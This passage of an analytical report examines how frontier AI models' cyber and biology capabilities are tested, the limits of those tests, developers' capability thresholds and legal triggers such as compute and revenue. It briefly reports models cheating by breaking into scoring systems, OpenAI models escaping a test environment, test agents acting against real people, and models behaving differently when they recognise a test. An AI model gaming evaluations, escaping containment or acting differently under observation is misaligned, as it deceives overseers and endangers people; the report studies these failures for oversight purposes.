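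None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming work it did not do. The problem is worse in security tests, because breaking into the scoring system takes the same kind of skill the test is meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

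METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability but did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on extrapolation from the long-term trend.

### Why a high score can overstate the practical effect

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The clearest evidence comes from the laboratory trial in which forecasters had overestimated the benefit of using models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly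 chosen half could also use leading language models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out an effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. By the usual calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. The trial also showed signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without them, and people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that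 Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

The models' high scores on written biology tests had suggested that they would help much more than this. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In the laboratory, people also had to handle cells and equipment, and the models' answers often included wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

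The trial used models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer ones. Most pre-release testing periods are too short for eight weeks of laboratory work, so a trial like this is better suited to checking how well faster tests predict practical results.

Results from AISI's cyber ranges need similar caution. Zero Energy, the simulated company, had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching for the attack, no cloud services and no real employees. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review had missed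 the mistake.

Irregular's results suggest that active defenders could matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the other skills tested, but scored only 52% on tasks that required avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own, but he warns that Zero Energy doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

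AISI's result can therefore be too low as a measure of the models' ability, because a larger budget or a better harness might reveal more skill. It can also be too high as a measure of what an attacker could achieve with them, because a good security team might stop the attack early.

### Who gets to test, and when

Outside testers often have little time with a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks. Testers also often share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

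AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released it, and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. AISI's twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours and would have taken more than a week one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. A tester whose access allowed only one run at a time might have completed only five or six in those four days.

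Access is largely voluntary, and a company can withdraw it, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, a former METR researcher, Lawrence Chan, told Axios. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, so the refusal was either temporary or less general than the reports suggested. AISI's own capacity had also shrunk for a time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in August in which its test agents took action against real people, and resumed most testing only around 1 October.

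Even testers with good access may not be free to publish everything. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR advises the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

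Tests just before a public release also come too late for risks inside the company. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities, so before staff used the model, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, the first check of this kind it had done. A day is enough to catch obvious bad behaviour, but too short for a trial like Hong's or for many repeated runs on a long cyber range.

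Testers must choose how securely to contain a model before they know how capable it is. That choice went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Tests could also miss dangerous capabilities, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

### Proposed improvements

The easiest improvement is for testers to report their limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and to show how the score changes as the token limit rises. In AISI's example, a model's score goes from 5% to 30% with a higher token limit. A reader could extend the line and estimate that the model would reach 50% with about 650 million tokens, or roughly $130 per run at the prices AISI quotes, which many attackers could afford. A reader who saw only the 5% score could not make that estimate.

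Such an estimate is also a forecast, and the line may level off before it reaches 50%. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Published limits don't show how good the harness was, so testers should describe the harness as well.

Some testers want to test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Earlier tests would give a developer more time to prepare safeguards before its staff use the model. But they can't replace tests of the finished model, since later training may add skills that an early checkpoint lacks. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a developer that tests 20 checkpoints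 has a 64% chance of at least one.

Harder private tasks would help with both saturation and memorisation, but they are expensive. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a benchmark built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark of 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million and still give only a rough success rate. Testers who kept the flaws secret would also leave the software's users exposed. OpenAI's method of using flaws disclosed after a model's knowledge cutoff avoids both problems, but testers need new flaws for each generation of models. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check, so a mistake like the one in Zero Energy's router could go unnoticed for longer.

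Retests after release can use better harnesses, larger budgets and tasks that did not exist before. AISI published GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy almost three months after OpenAI began releasing the model. CSIS recommends regular retests, and further ones whenever a model's performance changes materially. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond to a bad result by restricting access, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to gain the skills seen in Zero Energy during 2027. If he is right, defenders have between a month and about a year to prepare.

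## Capability thresholds in developers' safety policies

Several leading developers have voluntary safety policies that state in advance how they will respond to test results. Anthropic, the first major AI company to publish one, described its policy in 2023 as having an if-then structure. If a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company will not release it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place.

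A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the response. For example, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic must then protect the model's weights from theft by criminals and terrorists, and show that its filters can withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

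Under this design, the developer only has to notice in time that a model is reaching a threshold. That still depends on a forecast, though nobody has to predict the date.

### The forecast behind a safety margin

Developers test at intervals, and safeguards take time to build. A developer therefore has to start work while its models are still some way below the threshold, and this gap is the safety margin. Suppose models improve by a factor of $g$ each year, the longest wait between tests is $t_{\text{test}}$ years, and safeguards take $t_{\text{build}}$ years to build. The margin $M$ is wide enough if

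$$M \geq g^{\,t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{build}}}.$$

A developer that tests every three months and takes six months to put safeguards in place needs at least a 5.2-fold margin if models improve ninefold a year. If progress is twice as fast, so that models improve 81-fold a year, it needs at least a 27-fold margin.

The formula assumes that ability grows steadily. If ability jumps, a model can fall short of the margin in one test and exceed the threshold in the next. The margin is also too small if safeguards take longer to build than the developer expected.

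### Effective compute and Anthropic's early policy

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards were at risk of falling behind its models' capabilities. It defined only the next level in detail and committed to defining each further level before its models reached it, because it thought rules written too early would not last.

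The company measured its margin in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how well a developer uses it. A developer that doubles its computing power and also finds a training method twice as efficient has raised effective compute fourfold. More precisely, effective compute has grown by a factor of $K$ if the new model performs as well as the old one would have with $K$ times the training computation. If loss follows the simple scaling law $L = aC^{-b}$, then

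$$K = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/b}.$$

With $b = 0.05$, for example, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by about 7%, and a sixfold increase by about 9%.

Under the early policy, Anthropic retested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also aimed for a model that passed the tests to still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute.

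The company found this hard to do. In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and the company said its techniques could not confidently predict such a margin. It considered the risk small because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

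Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts. It also extended the interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their tests.

Effective compute is a poor measure of progress in a narrow capability. Anthropic planned to track it during pre-training on a weighted mix of data from areas such as coding and science, so it was an average across areas. Anthropic had no measure for improvements from post-training and better harnesses, so it retested after a fixed number of months to catch them.

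### The margin and the step to Mythos Preview

Anthropic has not published how much effective compute separates Claude Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't check directly whether the old margin would have held. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development allows a rough check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth in effective compute as an example of normal progress, with computing power and efficiency each tripling. If that growth takes one year, a sixfold margin lasts 9.8 months.

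A seven-month jump would leave less than three months to run the next test and build the safeguards. A 13-month jump, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, would alone exceed the margin. The calculation is only illustrative, because the ninefold rate is an example and skill at writing exploits may not follow effective compute.

The time limit would not have helped either. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview by 24 February. A test due every three or six months could easily have missed the increase in capability between the two models.

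A margin based on the task itself might not have given a warning either. On the five-level scale that Carlini and colleagues use for crashes, Opus 4.6 reached the third level once in about 7,000 runs and never got higher. If Anthropic had treated the fourth level as a warning and the fifth as the threshold, the next model would have passed both at once.

Anthropic noticed the jump because it tests each major model before release, whether or not a deadline has passed. But it did not yet have the safeguards for a general release, and safeguards can take a long time to prepare. Anthropic was already working on the biological safeguards for its third safety level in September 2023, and activated them twenty months later, in May 2025. It might have worked faster if a model had needed them sooner, but twenty months is about twice as long as the sixfold margin would last at ninefold growth.

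### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. This version separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The latest version covered here, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and keeps this separation.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because governments had been slow to act and it doubted that it could meet the strictest security requirements without their help. It had also found thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these results did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the matter.

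Version 3.4 has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and independence inside important organisations that sabotage by the model could lead to a catastrophe
- automating research, or greatly speeding it up, in fields such as AI, energy and weapons development

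None of them concerns hacking as such. The policy no longer uses effective compute to set the interval between tests. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it finds that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

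The promise to pause is also much narrower than it was. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 requires a delay in two situations involving models that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and its own safeguards are weaker. The company says it may still pause in other cases.

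Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic replies that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, those companies would set the pace. That argument is serious, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. People who rely on a voluntary policy have to allow for the chance that the company will change its mind.

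### Acting when a level cannot be ruled out

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has formal thresholds for hacking. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines two. A model is "High" if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

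In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. On 7 August, it said the same about GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model.

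OpenAI went from its first precautionary High rating to its first Critical one in about seven months. A safeguard that takes a year to build would not have been ready by then if OpenAI had started work on it in February.

Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar rule for its own thresholds: if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Such a rule makes sense if missing a dangerous ability would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $c$, and would prevent harm worth $h$ if the model has the ability. The developer should act if the probability $p$ that it has the ability satisfies

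$$p > \frac{c}{h}.$$

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should apply them whenever the probability that a model has the capability is above 5%. But among models with only a 6% chance of having it, 94% of the alarms will be false.

In cybersecurity, much of the harm from false alarms falls on defenders. Anthropic classifies exploit development as high-risk but sometimes legitimate, and notes that people often search for vulnerabilities for good reasons. A filter that blocks attackers will therefore also block some people trying to fix vulnerabilities.

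Precautionary ratings can also make it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic found that when it adopted safeguards without being sure they were necessary, it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same. A company has good reason to be careful when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, but a hospital can't learn from such a rating whether it is now easier to attack.

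False alarms matter less when progress is fast. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer that acts when a model's time horizon is half the dangerous length will be less than five months early. Even if OpenAI's High rating in February was premature, the company got some practice with the safeguards before stronger models arrived.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and sets a separate, lower alert threshold for its early-warning tests. The company originally planned to run these tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

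Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity in 2025. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

An alert threshold lets a company prepare without claiming that a model is already dangerous. It is useful only if the company has time to finish preparing before its models reach the dangerous level. Gemini's results suggest that a company can have enough time, but Mythos Preview's jump on the crash scale suggests that it won't always.

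### The release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to its partners in Project Glasswing, organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most from such models in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release them carelessly. Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders a head start before similar models became widely available. It later announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

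The company monitors partners' use of the model for activities that are almost never legitimate, such as creating computer worms, and for exploit development and vulnerability searches. It does not block any of these automatically, because trusted defenders need to do some of the same things as attackers.

The system card says that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed risks from weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The card covers hacking in a separate chapter. A reader who saw only the policy assessment's conclusions would have had little idea why Anthropic was withholding the model.

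The previous policy would not have required it either. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations, including the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits, as an ability that needed investigation, but it set no threshold. Anthropic promised to consult experts and consider restricting access to models with advanced hacking skills, or releasing them in stages. This was roughly the response it later chose, but the policy did not commit it to act. Under OpenAI's definitions, Mythos Preview would probably have counted as at least High, since it could find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them with almost no human help.

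The largest jump had therefore come in a domain where Anthropic had no formal threshold, and the company was cautious anyway. This is evidence that a developer can respond sensibly to a danger its thresholds don't cover, but weaker evidence that developers in general will, because the decision depended on Anthropic's judgement. A company with less money or a closer competitor might have decided differently. If there had been a threshold, outsiders would at least have known beforehand what to expect.

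A list of thresholds can also misdirect testing. Anthropic was testing for hacking anyway, but a company might never test for an ability that its list leaves out. Safety policies therefore need a rule for unexpected results, such as one limiting the first release of any model far ahead of its predecessor, even if the developer can't yet say which ability is dangerous.

### Restricting a model or restricting its skills

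OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently. It began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after classifying it as Critical, so even the highest level did not prevent a release. OpenAI said in its announcement that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities at first, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI also limits its security models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, to approved users.

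This arrangement lets ordinary users use a better model for programming, research and office work. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had restricted the whole of Mythos Preview, so someone who wanted to write a tax program with it could not.

OpenAI's approach depends much more on its filters than Glasswing does. An attacker who gets past them could use the model's hacking capabilities through any public account. With Glasswing, an attacker would first have to get access through a partner organisation or steal the model.

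The companies may differ mainly in timing. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview says that in future general releases of models with strong hacking skills, the company plans to block prohibited uses and, in most cases, exploit development. It restricted access to the whole model while it worked on those safeguards. Staged access can make up for a poor forecast because the developer can widen access as it learns more. But a head start is only useful until a competitor releases a similar model, and GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks.

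### Companies that set and interpret their own thresholds

Each of these companies writes its own thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them and can change the wording, which worries critics. Anthropic, for example, has reworded its threshold for automated research. In version 3.0 of its policy, the threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast.

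Five days later, the system card for Mythos Preview reported that technical staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The model could well have crossed the threshold under the reading that version 3.1 had just ruled out. Anthropic presented the change as a clarification and argues that faster work on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the model less than doubled the overall pace of progress.

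Even on the official reading, whether the threshold had been crossed depended on a judgement that outsiders can't check. The rate at which Anthropic's models were improving had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed because it attributed the identifiable gains to human researchers rather than AI. It gave external reviewers more detail than the public, and said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

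Anthropic changed a threshold for biological weapons in a similar way. The threshold originally covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams to develop new weapons. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, it already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. The company said it had intended the threshold for models whose help was closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and rewrote it along those lines in May.

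The change looks suspicious because the company narrowed the threshold after a model had arguably crossed it. But the old wording was too broad. It covered any general gain in a scientist's productivity, so it couldn't be used to separate dangerous models from harmless tools such as word processors.

Defenders of flexible policies argue that fixed thresholds set with little knowledge would be worse, and Anthropic's experience partly supports them. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help, measured by a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. A year later, the company concluded that abilities at that level did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. If it had been unable to change the rule, it might have assigned its limited security staff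 to a lesser danger while models got better at hacking.

This shows that someone has to be able to revise the thresholds, but not that the developer should make the final decision. An outside body could approve changes, or a company could announce them before seeing its next model's results. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

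Its own policy goes only a small way towards this. It requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model has crossed the automated AI research threshold and the report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would not trigger a mandatory review unless it could also automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

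## Legal thresholds and duties when capabilities are hard to foresee

Under a voluntary policy, a developer decides when a model needs extra safeguards. A law needs a trigger that regulators can check, preferably one that a company knows about before a dangerous model exists. Legislators have mostly chosen the computing power used in training or the size of the company, though neither is a good indicator of whether a model can break into a network.

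### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

A developer can estimate this number before training starts. For a model of the usual design,

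$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half of California's.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the AI Office, the Act's regulator for these models, within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that a model will meet it. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains this rule by noting that developers plan training and allocate computing power well in advance. A regulator could therefore hear about a model months before anyone can test it. The amount of compute is also hard to dispute because an auditor can count chips and hours,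 whereas competent testers can disagree about whether a network was "hardened".

The threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest with evidence that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This would often require proving that a model lacks a skill, which takes far more testing than proving that it has one. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* start with parameters, data and compute. The full list in the Act also includes benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of business users.

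But compute is a poor measure of any one skill. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by compute would put the weaker model first. The Act also compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is little help in judging hacking ability in particular. A model that could only attack software might not count as general-purpose.

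Both laws count the computing power used in post-training, but a modest amount of extra training can greatly change a narrow skill. OpenAI's specially trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, was much better at writing exploits than the general model GPT-5.5. Neither law counts the computing power a model uses when it runs, although a larger token budget can let the same model complete much longer security tasks.

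A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of $e$ each year, then after $t$ years a developer can match a model at the threshold $T$ with only

$$\frac{T}{e^{\,t}}$$

of training compute. With a threefold improvement each year, a developer could match a $10^{25}$ FLOP model two years later with $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and stay well below the European threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* anticipates this and calls for adjustments over time and for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. But a lower number would catch many ordinary models as well, because chips keep getting cheaper.

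The exact compute threshold hardly matters for frontier developers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that the threshold already captured every frontier model in July 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were presumably both above it, so it could not have been used to predict the difference between them. Compute thresholds can identify which developers should test for dangerous skills, but not when a skill appears.

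### Revenue and the case for regulating developers

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold, and Illinois' SB 315 has a revenue test too.

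Revenue tests spare small companies the cost of compliance. They also fit a broader argument that governments should regulate developers rather than individual models. If nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous, a list of dangerous models will always be out of date. A duty on the developer applies without the company having to predict which model will trigger it, and it can cover everything the developer does, including early checkpoints, models that only its staff use, and new harnesses for old models.

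But a company's revenue doesn't measure what its models can do. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a frontier model and fall below the revenue threshold. A small security firm could train an open-weight model to write exploits and fall below both kinds of threshold. A test based on research spending would cover the start-up but not the security firm.

The details of a legal threshold matter as much as the choice of trigger. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator had also earned at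 least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a new model during the months when people know least about it.

The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. Its definition of an incident leaves out structured testing, and the attack began during an internal test. The bill also covers systems that companies offer to others, while the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

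### A test of the skill itself

The US government has chosen a threshold based on direct tests of hacking skill. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking skills and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes each designation. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

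Such a test could identify a model like Mythos Preview regardless of its training compute or its developer's revenue. But it can be run only once the model exists, and it may be outdated within months as models improve. The order creates no duty to take part and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

| Trigger | Example | When a developer knows | How well it tracks hacking skill |
|---|---|---|---|
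| Training compute | EU AI Act, SB 53 | Before training | Poorly |
| Company revenue | SB 53, RAISE Act | After the previous year | Hardly at all |
| Training cost plus revenue from the system | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Cost before training, revenue after sales | Poorly |
| Score on a security test | US executive order (voluntary) | After training | Well, while the test is hard enough |

The triggers that developers know earliest, such as compute and revenue, are only loosely connected to a model's hacking skill. A law can use them to decide which developers must run tests, then use the test results to decide which safeguards those developers need. The EU has gone furthest toward combining triggers in this way.

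### The EU's Code of Practice

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help developers comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety chapter, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

A signatory writes a framework covering four specified risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached. It describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution,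 and the signatory must explain its assumptions.

METR has published a template showing what such a framework might look like. In one version, an example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence is a model that can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own. The August 2025 version includes safety margins, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and estimates of when the company may reach higher tiers (METR, 2025). Of these, only open-ended testing could reveal an ability nobody had thought to put in a tier.

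The Code also requires quick, often automated tests during development, before full evaluations. Each signatory chooses when to run these tests, based for example on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or wider user access. A developer that retests only after a certain increase in training compute could miss a jump in capabilities from post-training, so using several kinds of trigger is safer.

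Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. This report may arrive weeks after the company's own staff have begun using the model. According to BCLP, a law firm, signatories must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

### What a duty to forecast is worth

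Forecasts of narrow capabilities have been too unreliable to justify letting a company skip tests or delay safeguards. A regulator who had relied on AISI's prediction for Zero Energy, or on the experts' forecast for the virology test, would have acted too late.

A forecast can still help a company decide when to start preparing. The company should weigh the cost of safeguards against the harm they would prevent. The relevant probability is that a model will reach the next tier before the company could finish building the safeguards. If the harm would be much larger than the cost, even a small chance is reason enough to start, so the early end of the forecast range matters much more than the central estimate.

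Under the Cybench forecast from February 2025, a company that needed a year to build safeguards would have started in December 2025 if it relied on the best guess, and in April 2025 if it relied on the early end of the interval. Mythos Preview solved the whole benchmark in April 2026, so only the earlier start would have been in time.

To be useful, a forecast has to include the task, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring cheating. It should also include separate predictions for finding flaws and exploiting them, dates for several probabilities, and the time the safeguards will take. For example, a company might give a 5% chance that by March 2027 one of its models will complete a named cyber range in at least half of 20 runs, with 100 million tokens per run, and a 50% chance that this will happen by October 2027. The company should also say what result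 would make it revise those dates.

Companies would have reasons to write bad forecasts. A late date makes a model look like a less urgent concern, and a very wide range can hardly be wrong. A regulator could discourage both by scoring forecasts after the event, but a company may pass only one or two tiers in several years, which is too few to judge it by. Requiring forecasts on ordinary benchmarks as well would help, because those results arrive every few months. The Code also lets signatories use forecasts they make jointly with other providers, which would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient date.

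A hospital deciding when to replace its computers can't use a forecast that only the regulator sees. Signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office but don't always have to publish even a summary. A government could combine the companies' forecasts and publish the range without revealing any one company's plans.

### How governments reacted in 2026

Meserole told Congress that AI models' hacking skills in 2026 followed a long-standing trend, but the US government prepared its response in a hurry. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* reports that Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying he didn't want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And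 Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation.

Thirty days is long enough for some tests, but not for a laboratory trial like Hong's. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy, a tester running one attempt at a time could complete about 46 runs in that period, slightly more than the 42 needed to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one. At GPT-6 Astra's slower pace, the tester could complete only 16.

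The order gave agencies until 1 August to create the benchmark and the voluntary framework. In July, Constantin quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years were "saturated in months".

On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government says it met its deadline, but outsiders can't judge whether the test is hard enough.

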